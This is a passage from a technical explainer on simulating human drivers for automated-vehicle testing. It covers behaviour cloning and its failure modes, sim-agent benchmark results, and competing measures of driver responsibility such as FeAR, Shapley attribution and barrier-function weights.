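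Waymo's *Challenges* says that the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboards. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), published in July, lists these scores under the 2025 version of the metric:

| Model | Realism | Motion | Interactions | Map | Error of the closest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 1.30 m |
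| VBD | 0.720 | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 1.47 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.399 | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 7.51 m |

SMART-R1 is a token model with an added stage of reinforcement learning, and VBD is a diffusion model. Token models have dominated the leaderboard for several years, and TrajTok, a token model with a redesigned list of movements, won the 2025 challenge. Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because Waymo added the red-light measure in 2025 and changed how it calculates time to collision.

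A model with a poor safety record can still get a high realism score. Almost no recorded car crashes, so a model whose cars crash in 1% of simulations gets about 0.99 on the collision measure, while one whose cars crash in 0.1% gets about 0.999. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score in the comparison, 0.755, but collided more often than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. Those agents scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 with a little of it.

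The score also excludes road users who arrive after the simulation starts. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports that the official evaluator selects a subset of road users and favours those with a long enough recorded future, so strange behaviour by others may not count. The paper therefore measures how often abnormal events happen among all moving road users as well. These gaps matter more as developers start to train on the score itself, as *RLFTSim* (2026) does.

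### Small errors that grow

A clone learns from situations that human drivers got into, but in closed loop it has to act in situations that its own actions created. If the clone drifts 20 centimetres to the left, its next input shows a car slightly off-centre, which is rarer in the recordings, so its next prediction is likely to be a little worse and the car may drift further.

Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car somewhere no driver in the recordings went, and every later action is wrong too. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about

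ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2

This is why, under the standard bound, cloning adds at most on the order of εT² bad steps. Kieto's policy makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. If one decision in 10,000 is a mistake, the worst case is about 72 bad steps in a one-minute drive, or 3.6 seconds. Doubling the drive to two minutes roughly quadruples that, to 14.4 seconds.

If the car instead gets back on course within a second of each mistake, the expected total for one minute is only 2.4 bad steps, and it grows in proportion to the length of the drive. Recovery therefore matters at least as much as the initial error rate. Kieto reports that the final policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes recovered from large deviations. One likely reason is that its demonstrations began up to 25 centimetres off-centre and up to three degrees off course, so they included small corrections.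 But the car was alone on the road, and Kieto did not test recovery systematically.

Errors matter more in traffic, because one car's error becomes part of the next car's input. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained three clones on HighD and ran them on a simulated three-lane motorway. They compared the clones with three standard car-following rules fitted to the same data, and with cars that accelerated at random.

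| Model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based models | 0–0.06% | 0% |
| Clone, single action | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| Clone, mixture of actions | 49.4% | 41.2% |
| Clone, attention network | 44.6% | 5.0% |
| Random acceleration | 90.8% | 52.2% |

The rule-based models' formulas make them keep a safe distance, so their low crash rates are not evidence that they are humanlike. The clones were also small and learned only from fixed recordings. They all received the same inputs, so the differences between them come from their network designs. The attention network, which represents interactions between cars more fully, almost never left the road but still crashed nearly as often as the mixture model.

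One remedy is to shift the recorded positions slightly during training, so that the clone learns to correct small errors. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues tested two such methods and found no improvement. They suggest that random shifts are a poor imitation of the errors a clone makes. Another remedy, DAgger, is to run the clone and ask an expert what to do in each situation the clone reaches. That works when the expert is a computer program, but nobody can ask the driver of a recorded car what they would have done from a different position.

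Zhang, Karkus and colleagues propose a compromise called CAT-K. They first train the clone in the usual way, then run it in closed loop. At each step, the procedure picks, from the clone's 32 most probable tokens, the one that brings the car closest to where the real car went next. The clone then learns to choose the token that best returns the car to its recorded path. If the real driver turned left, the training run turns left too, as long as the clone gives that turn a reasonably high probability. If the procedure instead chose at random among the five most probable tokens, the car would sometimes go straight on, and the clone would be trained to cut across the junction to return to the recorded path. Training on these randomly chosen runs lowered the realism score from 0.758 to 0.648.

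With CAT-K, a network of seven million parameters scored 0.770 under the 2024 version of the metric, compared with 0.761 for a network of the same family with 102 million parameters. Part of the gain came from a better list of tokens and other tuning. A carefully tuned clone of the same size scored 0.767 without CAT-K, so closed-loop training itself added only about 0.003. For the single-car planner, CAT-K reduced collisions from 5.7% to 4.2% in a test on 880 scenes. The extra stage took about 26 hours on eight high-end processors, on top of about 54 hours of ordinary training. It also needs a clone that already assigns a high probability to the real driver's choice, so it cannot teach manoeuvres that the clone has not learned at all.

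### Effects mistaken for causes

A clone can make accurate predictions from a cue that has no influence on the driver, a problem researchers call causal confusion. Suppose the input for M includes whether M's own brake lights are on. In the recordings, the lights are nearly always on when the driver is braking, so the clone learns to rely heavily on them. But the lights come on because the driver brakes. In a simulation, M starts with its lights off, which the clone associates with not braking, so M may never begin to brake even as it closes in on the car ahead.

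Using the driver's previous action as an input can cause a similar problem. Imagine a driver who brakes once a minute for three seconds, in a recording with ten steps a second. A policy that repeats the last action is right in 598 of the 600 steps in each minute, and wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. This policy would be 99.7% accurate on the recording, but it would never brake in closed loop.

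Whether a cue is misleading depends on how the model is used. R's planner can see the real M's brake lights, which are excellent evidence that M is slowing down. The same cue fails in a simulator, where the clone itself has to decide when M brakes. The clone can use the brake lights of the car in front of M, because M's driver reacts to them. Both cars' brake lights correlate strongly with M's braking in the recordings, so the modeller needs other knowledge to tell which lights influence M's braking and which result from it.

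Removing the misleading cue can help, but it often removes useful information too. Kieto's policy does not receive its own earlier throttle and brake commands, but it could infer much of that information from the recent speeds and accelerations it does receive. Removing those as well would leave it without a measure of its speed. The images contain another possible false cue. Kieto discloses that the simulator drew green dots along the lane while the camera was recording, and a policy could learn to follow these dots, which real roads don't have.

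Closed-loop training may also help. If the simulated M fails to brake when the real one did, CAT-K's target is still a movement back towards the recorded path, which usually means slowing down. The clone then gets examples of braking that starts with the brake lights off. This remedy takes the same amount of computation as before, and it works only if the simulator updates the brake lights to match the clone's own actions.

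### Too few examples of what matters most

Ordinary driving consists mostly of holding a lane and a speed, so a clone has few training examples of anything else. Kieto tried to correct this when collecting data. For each starting point, a program worked out whether the car could turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction, and collected autopilot runs until it had enough of each. Even so, 89% of the resulting examples show straight driving, because the car spends most of each 30-second run approaching or leaving the junction. The car brakes in only 2% of the examples. During training, the error on right turns remained about twice as large as the error on straight driving.

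Developers cannot ask the public to produce near misses the way they can ask an autopilot to make more turns. They can instead give extra weight to the rare events already in the data, but the clone then overestimates how common those events are, as happened with Song's cut-in predictions. Collecting much more data avoids this distortion, though Cheng and colleagues found that the amount needed grows as the event becomes rarer.

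A third option is to invent the dangerous behaviour. In *WorldOcc*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) clone ordinary traffic from recordings, but train dangerous drivers by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated driver learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They give a large reward for hitting the automated car. This produces as many hard tests as a developer wants. But the dangerous drivers don't learn from people, so the results can't show how often real drivers would cause such situations, or whether they would cause them in the same way.

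### Cars that do not respond to a change of plan

Unlike a replayed car, a clone can in principle react when R, running new software, enters the gap earlier than it did in the recording. But drivers on ramps tend to merge when the car behind has already left room, so a clone learns from few examples of M responding when R pushes into a closing gap.

Waymo's challenge does not test this, since the model controls the automated car too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that such a model can coordinate everyone's movements to avoid a crash, because the automated car always moves as the model predicts. In their test, the model does not control the automated car. They used 2,636 scenes from the nuPlan dataset and made the car follow a different path from the recorded one, for example with a different turn, an extra lane change or a sudden stop. They checked each path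 by hand to ensure the surrounding drivers could reasonably avoid a collision. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the automated car and were at fault.

| Model | Model controls every car | Automated car takes a changed path |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | – | 0.983 |
| MTR, a trajectory predictor | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| VBD, a diffusion model | 0.082 | 0.228 |
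| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

The clones cause about 85% fewer collisions than a replay, so they do respond. But SMART's collision rate is 11 times as high as when it controls every car. Some of that increase arises because Zhang, Peng and colleagues chose scenes in which the changed path creates a conflict. Without a human result for comparison, it is unclear how many of these collisions an attentive driver would have avoided. The ranking of the models is more informative. CAT-K made SMART more realistic but no better at responding, and MTR did almost as well as the token models even though its average position error was three times as large.

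One remedy is to have the clone update its predictions more often. Updating more than once a second generally reduced collisions, because the clone's predictions reflected the automated car's actions sooner. But each update also adds a small error. In Waymo's challenge, where there is nothing unexpected to respond to, these errors outweigh the benefit, and models score better by updating less often than once every two seconds. Waymo therefore requires more frequent updates.

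The design of the traffic model also affects how often the automated car collides. *AutoWorld* (2026) used an outside planner to drive the car while a learned model controlled the rest of the traffic. With a rule-based planner, the car's collision rate was 10.5% in AutoWorld's traffic and 34.5% in traffic from an older model, Nexus. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%.

ReactSim-Bench also found that about 10% of SMART's accelerations were physically implausible, compared with 0.2% in the recordings and almost none for VBD. One likely cause is that SMART picks motion tokens from a fixed list, and consecutive tokens do not always join smoothly. TrajTok's redesigned list reduced the figure to 3%.

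### Tests of humanlike behaviour

A clone can avoid every failure described so far and still not drive like a person. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for specific human habits in the predictions of three models trained on NGSIM motorway data. CSP-LSTM is a clone that learns from the recent paths of a car and its neighbours. BIP-KM infers which lane a driver is heading for and predicts a physically possible path there, ignoring other traffic. IPBT combines a similar inference with neural networks and checks for collisions between predicted paths. For predictions five seconds ahead, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.5 metres for CSP-LSTM, 5.6 for IPBT and 6.2 for BIP-KM.

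The first habit concerns who goes first at a merge. For each pair of cars, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated

lead = time for the motorway car to reach the merge point − time for the ramp car to reach it

with both times based on current speeds. When the lead is large and positive, the ramp car should go first, and when it is close to zero, either might. All three models reproduced the human pattern almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match. This is a weaker result than it seems. BIP-KM did as well as the others without taking any other car into account, so a model can pass this test merely by extending each car's motion.

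The second habit is the courtesy lane change, in which a driver on the motorway moves over to make room for a merging car. In the five seconds before a merge on US-101, human drivers changed lanes significantly more often when they were due to reach the merge point within a second of the ramp car. None of the models showed this difference. CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest position error, predicted fewer lane changes near merges than the other two models. Most drivers stay in their lane, so a model can keep its average error low by rarely predicting lane changes.

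Two features of the test weaken this finding. The human pattern was significant (p = 0.037) in only one of ten comparisons (five time windows on two roads), so it may be partly chance. The analysis also used only each model's most likely path. If a model correctly gave every driver a 20% chance of changing lanes, its most likely path would never include a lane change. Drawing many futures from each model, as Waymo's challenge does, would be a fairer test.

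Srinivasan and colleagues also counted how often a predicted car came within 30 centimetres of another vehicle. All three models generally did so more often than human drivers, and the clone did especially badly in I-80's dense traffic. Some of these close calls happened only because the other cars kept to their recorded paths and could not react to the predicted car.

Comparing overall statistics can be even more misleading than average error, because the right mix of speeds and distances is weak evidence that each car brakes at the right moment. Jiang and colleagues measured how closely each model's distributions of speed, acceleration, following distance and relative speed matched those of real drivers, with zero being a perfect match. The single-action clone scored 0.03, the best of all eight models, although it had the highest crash rate of the three clones. Cars that accelerated at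 random scored 0.05, while the rule-based models, which hardly ever crashed, scored between 0.23 and 0.31.

More recent tests cover more habits. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) checks its model, a trained policy rather than a clone, against ten crossing behaviours documented in earlier studies. To test for impatience, the simulation repeatedly presents a pedestrian at the kerb with the same gap in traffic, which the pedestrian refuses at first. The longer the wait, the more often the simulated pedestrian accepts the gap, as real people do. A clone whose input covers only the last second or so would probably fail this test, however much data it had learned from, because its input would not show how long the pedestrian had been waiting.

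## How to measure responsibility without inferring whole objectives

Suppose M's driver holds speed, R brakes hard near the end of the ramp, and another car hits R from behind. M's driver contributed to the crash if easing off would have let R merge safely. This doesn't settle whether the driver was willing to make room, because a driver can ease off too late to help, or block a gap without noticing that anyone wants it. Blame depends on further facts, such as what the driver could see and who had priority.

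Researchers use the word "responsibility" for causal contribution, willingness and blame, and a high score is praise in some papers and criticism in others. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) treats causal contribution as necessary but not sufficient for blame or legal liability, which also depend on what people knew and why they acted. Existing measures cover contribution or willingness, and none can determine blame.

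### Desired controls and a safety margin

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, measure each road user's willingness to keep an interaction safe by estimating how far they depart from their desired control. The desired control is the acceleration or steering they would choose if nobody else were there. The modeller does not have to work out how each road user values comfort, progress and the other's welfare.

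The method needs a precise condition for keeping safe, which a control barrier function provides. This function, b, turns the positions of the cars into a safety margin that is positive while they are far enough apart and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, the condition is

rate of change of b + b ≥ 0

A margin of 1 can therefore shrink by at most 1 per second, and a margin of 0.1 by at most 0.1 per second. At zero the margin cannot shrink, so cars that always meet the condition never cross the limit. The modeller can allow faster or slower shrinking by replacing the second b with another increasing function of b.

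Engineers often use this condition as a safety filter, which takes a robot's desired command and finds the closest command that satisfies the condition. Remy and colleagues apply the filter to several road users at once, and use it to describe people's behaviour. If two cars have desired speeds d₁ and d₂, the model predicts the speeds u₁ and u₂ that minimise

γ₁(u₁ − d₁)² + γ₂(u₂ − d₂)²

while meeting the barrier condition. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A high γ makes it costly for that car to depart from its desired speed, so the other car has to do more of the adjusting. A higher γ therefore means less responsibility, which is easy to misread.

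### Two cars on a single-track lane

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a lane too narrow for them to pass. Measured in car lengths, car 1 is at position 0 and car 2 is at 1.5. Car 1's driver wants to move at 1 car length per second, and car 2's driver wants to move at −1, which is the same speed in the opposite direction. The margin is

b = (x₁ − x₂)² − 1

which reaches zero when the bumpers touch. It is now 2.25 − 1 = 1.25.

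The margin changes at a rate of 2(x₁ − x₂)(u₁ − u₂), which is −3(u₁ − u₂) at these positions. The barrier condition is therefore −3(u₁ − u₂) + 1.25 ≥ 0, so the cars can approach each other at no more than 0.42 car lengths per second. The drivers want to approach at 2 car lengths per second, so together they have to reduce that speed by 1.58.

Let γ₁ be 0.8 and γ₂ be 0.2. At the minimum, γ₁ times car 1's departure equals γ₂ times car 2's departure, because otherwise shifting a little of the adjustment from one car to the other would reduce the total. Car 1 therefore makes a fifth of the adjustment, 0.32, and car 2 makes the other four-fifths, 1.27. Car 1 continues at 0.68, while car 2, whose driver wanted to come forward at 1, reverses at 0.27. (This leaves out two small terms in the full method.)

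Suppose an observer sees only those two speeds and wants to recover the weights. In this example, γ₁ is car 2's share of the total departure, so the observer has to assume a desired speed for each driver to calculate it. The table keeps car 2's assumed desired speed at −1 and varies car 1's.

| Assumed desired speed of car 1 | Departure of car 1 | Departure of car 2 | Fitted γ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
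| 0.7 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.49 |

The split of responsibility depends on the speed we assume car 1's driver wanted. If that speed was 0.7, the driver gave up almost nothing and car 2's driver made nearly all of the adjustment. If it was 2, the two drivers contributed about equally. Every row reproduces the observed speeds exactly, so we cannot tell from this recording which assumption is right.

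Even when the method has a driver's wish right, the score can give an odd result if it is read as a judgement. Suppose one driver wants to travel at 40 m/s and slows to 30 to let R in, while another wants to travel at 30 and slows to 28. The first driver slows by five times as much and so appears much more accommodating, despite ending up faster, because the score counts giving up an unreasonable wish as accommodation.

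### Weights learned from a driving simulator

To fit the weights, a computer solves the filter for every recorded moment, compares the resulting controls with what people did, and adjusts γ to reduce the difference. The filter minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, so the computer can solve it quickly and calculate how a small change in γ would change the solution. Real drivers sometimes break the barrier condition, so an extra term allows small violations but penalises them heavily. Another term slightly penalises large controls.

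The right weights vary with the situation, so Remy and colleagues use a small neural network to calculate them from the cars' relative position and velocity. They also build in a symmetry, so that swapping the two cars swaps their weights. Without this symmetry, a network trained on a single encounter gave poor results when the cars changed places, unless the training data included copies with the cars swapped.

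The method quickly recovered the correct weights from artificial data. However, the same kind of filter had generated those data from known desired controls, so the test could not show what happens when the assumed desired controls are wrong.

The human data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do where a motorway entrance and exit overlap. Nobody recorded what these drivers wanted, so the researchers wrote a rule to specify it. The rule assumes that drivers steer towards the other lane more sharply the longer the change takes. It also assumes that a driver who is behind wants to hold speed, and that a driver who is ahead wants to accelerate if the other car is catching up. A driver in front who holds speed while the other car catches up therefore departs from the assumed wish.

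In one recorded encounter, a car started 3 metres behind another, travelling 2 m/s faster, and overtook it. The model assigned more responsibility to the slower car at first, when its driver had to brake. After the faster car overtook, its responsibility rose because its driver now wanted to change lanes but the slower car was in the way. Across all encounters in which the faster car overtook, the model learned that the slower driver gives way.

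When both cars started side by side at the same speed, either driver might go first, and the network assigned them equal responsibility in every position. It had averaged two opposite outcomes, as a clone with a single output does when half the drivers accelerate and half brake, so Remy and colleagues called for a probabilistic version. They also acknowledged that finding the best rule for desired controls is difficult and that they didn't know how to improve theirs.

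### What the weights cost in accuracy

Remy and colleagues published the probabilistic version in 2026. Its network produces a range of possible weights for each scene, based on up to three seconds of movement by as many as six cars. In an artificial test, two road users approached each other in a corridor, and each was equally likely to do most of the adjusting. The network recovered both possibilities instead of averaging them.

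For real traffic, they used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection in the INTERACTION dataset. They assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene, which cars reached as they left the junction. Nobody can observe a driver's true γ, so the researchers could not check their estimates directly. Instead, they used the weights to predict each car's movement over the next second. They also trained a similar network to predict the controls directly, without a safety filter.

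| Method | Average displacement error | Predictions more than 1 m out at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.140 m | 1.3% |
| Responsibility weights, five versions | 0.178–0.221 m | 8.7–10.1% |
| Every driver follows the assumed wish | 0.406 m | 49.3% |

The weights contain useful information, since using them roughly halves the error of the assumed wishes alone. Compared with direct prediction, the average error is only 4 to 8 centimetres higher, but large errors are about seven or eight times as common. An error of more than a metre within one second is serious for a planner, and the method takes nearly half a second to produce 32 samples, so R's planner would do better with the direct prediction.

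Someone who wants to know who gave way might accept these errors in return for an interpretable number, provided it measures what its name suggests. The two versions with the lowest average errors, 0.178 and 0.185 metres, assigned the same weight to every car in every scene, so their weights don't show who gave way. They predicted well on average because most cars in the recording were travelling at a steady speed, but they also had the highest rates of large errors. Average error is therefore a poor basis for choosing a version for this purpose.

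The more informative versions have a different problem, which follows from the small penalty on the controls. Call the strength of that penalty β. When no other car is close enough for the barrier condition to matter, the model predicts

acceleration = γd / (γ + β)

where d is now the desired acceleration. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model assumes that a driver wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the driver holds a steady speed, the best-fitting γ is 0, which is supposed to mean great willingness to accommodate others. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s², it is about −0.03, an even more "responsible" value. (Three of the five versions allow negative weights, which reward a driver for departing from the assumed wish.) There may be nobody to accommodate in either case. The driver may simply not want to go at 10 m/s.

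In the example that Remy and colleagues examine most closely, a green car approaches the stop after a red car has arrived, and the green car's weight becomes increasingly negative. They regard this as sensible, because the driver who arrives later should give way. But that driver would probably have slowed for the stop even without the red car, and any braking looks like giving way if the driver is assumed to want to reach 10 m/s.

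The method therefore still assumes an objective, although a much smaller one. A desired speed of 10 m/s is a simple reward function with a single feature. The filter also assumes near-optimal choice, because it expects drivers to jointly stay safe with the least change to their desired actions. The paper's objections to SVO, that objectives are uncertain and people may not choose optimally, also apply here, but less strongly. The modeller has to guess only one action at a time, and could check that guess against recordings of people driving on an empty road.

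### Using constant speed as the reference

The modeller can avoid guessing wishes by comparing each person's behaviour with what would have happened if they had kept moving as before. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, do this for robots moving among pedestrians. At each moment, they project both paths forward at constant velocity and calculate

conflict potential = 1 − predicted closest distance / sum of the two radii

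with a minimum of zero. If each has a radius of half a metre and they would pass with their centres 40 centimetres apart, the conflict potential is 0.6. They give it more weight as the encounter approaches. An individual's responsibility is the share of the total conflict that the individual removes by changing speed or direction. A second score, engagement, measures how much someone made the conflict worse.

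When a robot and a pedestrian named Alice approach each other head-on in simulation and both step aside equally, each scores 50% for resolving the conflict. In another simulation, the robot comes up behind Alice without reacting to her, and she has to jump out of the way. Alice correctly scores 100% and the robot zero, but anyone who read the scores as blame would fault Alice instead of the robot. Probst and colleagues call the robot's behaviour completely unacceptable, and warn that the score does not directly show whether conduct was right or wrong.

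Constant speed is also a poor reference when people have other reasons to change course. If M's driver slows for a bend just as R reaches the gap, the method credits the driver with resolving the conflict. Probst and colleagues say that the ideal reference would be each person's best path to their goal, but that the necessary information is usually unavailable. Improving the reference in this way would again require inferring an objective.

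### How much one driver narrows another's options

George and colleagues measure causal contribution by how much one road user reduces the choices left to another. They call this feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR. For M's effect on R, it is

FeAR = (R's options after M's expected move − R's options after M's actual move) / R's options after M's expected move

R's options are the combinations of acceleration and direction that avoid a collision over a short period. A positive score means M was assertive towards R, and a negative score means M was courteous. A score of 1 means M left R no way to avoid a collision.

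Suppose R has 18 collision-free options if M eases off, 12 if M holds speed and 6 if M accelerates.

| M's action | R's options | FeAR if drivers should hold speed | FeAR if drivers should ease off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | 18 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Hold speed | 12 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accelerate | 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The calculation depends on the expected move, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*, and not on what either driver wants. In the table, holding speed is neutral or assertive depending on which move is expected. They show a similar effect with a person walking towards two others. One of the pair steps to the right, which counts as courteous if people normally keep going and assertive if the custom is to move left.

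Speeding up does not always count as aggressive under this score. In one example with crossing paths, a road user who slows down stays in the way and scores 0.1, while one who accelerates clears the path sooner and scores −0.2. Some of the "competitive" left turns in Shanghai might look better by this measure.

It can also assign a contribution to both parties in a crash. When a following car accelerates and the car ahead brakes a third as hard, they collide. The follower scores 0.5 for its effect on the leader, and the leader scores 0.2 for its effect on the follower. The scores need not add up to 1, because each compares a different person's options.

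The current version of FeAR treats vehicles as if they could accelerate in any direction, so it counts sideways movements that no car can make. It leaves out whatever happened before the short period it analyses, so if M's driver sped up ten seconds ago to close the gap and is now holding speed, the score may show no contribution. It also takes too long to calculate for real-time planning.

Remy and colleagues list crash analysis as one application of their responsibility weights, but George and colleagues object that the method does not model causation and so cannot assign responsibility for a past event. The single-track example supports this objection, since different assumed wishes gave completely different answers for the same event. FeAR also needs an assumption, the expected move, but this is a norm that people can debate openly, whereas investigators may never establish a driver's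 unspoken wish.

### When no single driver makes the difference

Suppose M and a lorry in the next lane are both about to move into the only gap R can use. If either held back, the other would still fill it. Replacing one driver's action at a time leaves R with the same options, so both drivers have a FeAR of zero even though together they block the gap.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solve this by replacing the actions of a whole group at once. They look for the smallest groups that make a difference, and rank their members above anyone whose influence depends on those groups. In a simulated scene where a robot crosses the path of several pedestrians, the group score detects a joint effect of the robot and one pedestrian on another pedestrian that the individual scores miss.

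The number of possible groups grows quickly, and seven other road users can form 127 of them. The simulations use a simple grid with 17 possible moves and treat standing still as the expected move for everyone. George and colleagues observe in the 2025 paper that standing still is fine in a supermarket aisle but not in the fast lane of a road.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) starts from the outcome and calculates how much less likely each participant could have made it. In its example, two automated vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first vehicle would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance.

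| Vehicles that still fail to brake | Probability of a crash if any other vehicle brakes |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The method uses the Shapley value, which averages each participant's effect over every order in which the participants could be added. If the second vehicle brakes, the first vehicle's failure to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If the second vehicle also fails to brake, the first vehicle's failure raises the risk from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The first vehicle's responsibility is the average of the two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the second vehicle. These add up to 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because that risk would have existed even if both had braked.

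Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first gets a higher score because its brakes were more likely to work. This is a reasonable measure of who could have prevented the crash, but it can be a perverse measure of fault. Suppose the second vehicle stops badly because its owner neglected the tyres. With good tyres, it too would have had only a 20% chance of failing to stop, and both vehicles would have scored 0.48. The worn tyres halve the second vehicle's responsibility and raise the first's by a third. To correct this, the analysis would have to include the earlier decision to drive on those tyres. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

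Any such analysis also requires a model of what the other road users would have done instead. Mu and Najib assume that the others would have done whatever made the crash least likely, which suits the question of what was avoidable. But to estimate what would probably have happened if M had eased off, an investigator needs a realistic model of how R and the car behind R would have responded. A clone could serve as that model if its training data included enough similar responses.

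### What drivers usually do and what they should do

Behaviour cloning can help with the references that all these methods need. A clone trained on recordings of people driving with nobody else nearby could estimate desired controls, and Remy and colleagues suggest learning them with a generative model. This should work best on an open motorway. A busy junction may have few such recordings, and those made at night may not show what drivers want in the rush hour.

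A clone trained on ordinary traffic would be the wrong source for those controls, because its predictions already include concessions to other people. If drivers in M's position usually ease off for R, the clone predicts that they will. A driver who eases off then hardly departs from the prediction, and so gets little credit under the method for making room.

Such a clone is more useful for describing what other road users could expect. Of the hundred drivers in M's position, 73 eased off, so R's software would have had some basis for predicting that M would too. That prediction matters when investigators judge whether R's plan was reasonable. It does not show that M's driver had a duty to ease off, or that the 27 who held speed did anything wrong.

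The lane-swapping data show how far drivers' habits can differ from their duties. Remy and colleagues say an expert might, for example, state that the car behind should yield to the car in front. Their model learned the opposite from the full dataset, because drivers who started behind but were travelling faster tended to overtake. The model described the participants correctly, but a regulator who turned its weights into a standard would be requiring slower drivers to yield to anyone approaching quickly from behind.

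One possible remedy is to begin with usual behaviour and shift it towards safer actions. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, do this while training automated cars to merge in simulation. Their reference policy is

reference probability ∝ current probability × exp(−β × predicted risk)

where β here sets how strongly the reference favours low-risk actions, and the predicted risk is an average over the worst simulated outcomes. A car's responsibility is the amount by which the risk of its action exceeds the average risk under the reference. When β is zero, the reference is simply current behaviour.

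CARGO uses the behaviour of the automated cars being trained as the current behaviour. Suppose a modeller used a clone of human drivers instead, and the predicted risk for M's driver was 1 for easing off and 3 for holding speed. The table shows the excess risk of holding speed.

| Reference | 73% of drivers ease off | 5% of drivers ease off |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour (β = 0) | 1.46 | 0.10 |
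| Shifted towards safety (β = 1) | 1.90 | 0.56 |

A standard based on what people usually do becomes more lenient as driving gets worse. Holding speed is equally dangerous in both columns, but where hardly anyone eases off, a driver who holds speed appears almost blameless by the usual standard. Shifting the reference helps, but the driver's score is still less than a third of what it would be on the more considerate road. A larger β would reduce the difference, and someone would have to decide how large to make it.

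Teng and colleagues use these scores to decide which cars' behaviour most needs correcting during training. In dense traffic, all the ramp cars merged without a collision in 31% of test runs, compared with 13% when training treated every car as equally responsible. The crash rates were 4.7% and 6.7%, respectively. The scores were therefore useful for training, but these results do not show whether blame based on them would be fair. The scores also depend on learned predictions of how other cars will respond and how risky the results will be.

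A normative standard sets out what a driver ought to do, whether or not most drivers do it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one attempt at such a standard for automated cars. It specifies safe distances and a "proper response" to each dangerous situation. Under RSS, a vehicle is responsible for a collision if it failed to make that response. George and colleagues object that departing from the rules can sometimes benefit other people. They suggest using the proper response as FeAR's expected move, so an analyst can see whether a departure reduced or increased the options of people nearby.

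Human habits are a particularly doubtful standard for automated cars, because these cars sense and react differently from people. George and colleagues argue that the expected move should take account of traffic law, social norms and physical limits, and that people from several fields should help choose it. Researchers use human data to build Waymo's "careful and competent" reference driver, but it is also a normative standard, because someone has to decide what counts as careful.

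George and colleagues propose using their measure as a first step, to search large collections of traffic recordings for cases in which one road user severely restricted another. Experts would then examine what the people involved knew, what they intended and what the law required.

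## Which kind of model holds up in unfamiliar situations

Every model described so far depends on recordings, and R will eventually meet a situation that the recordings do not contain. The ramp may be shorter than any in the data, local drivers may follow different customs, or R itself may do something that no human driver would do. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training and use.

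The argument for modelling objectives is that people's goals change less than their movements. Suppose that in the recordings, vehicles joining ahead of M were at most 2 m/s slower than M, and M's driver always held speed when the gap was 30 metres. Now a lorry joins 30 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower than M, so if M holds speed the gap will close in 3 seconds instead of at least 15. A clone that relies on distance may predict that M holds speed. An objective-based model calculates that M would then hit the lorry, so it predicts braking. It can do this without a recording of such a lorry, as long as its reward function penalises collisions.

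However, an error in the objective also carries over to unfamiliar situations. If a reward function has no feature for Germany's keep-right rule, fitting can turn drivers' habit of following the rule into a preference for the right side of the road. In Britain, where people drive on the left, a model with this preference would predict that drivers settle in the overtaking lane, which is on the right. A clone trained in Germany might make the same error, so modelling objectives has no advantage in this case.

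### A merge with a simulated driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), compared the two approaches in a simulation where they wrote the human's reward themselves. An automated car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two lorries ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A human-driven car is behind the automated car, in the middle or left lane. The automated car makes the most progress by moving left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. It can also let the human pass and merge behind, but that takes longer.

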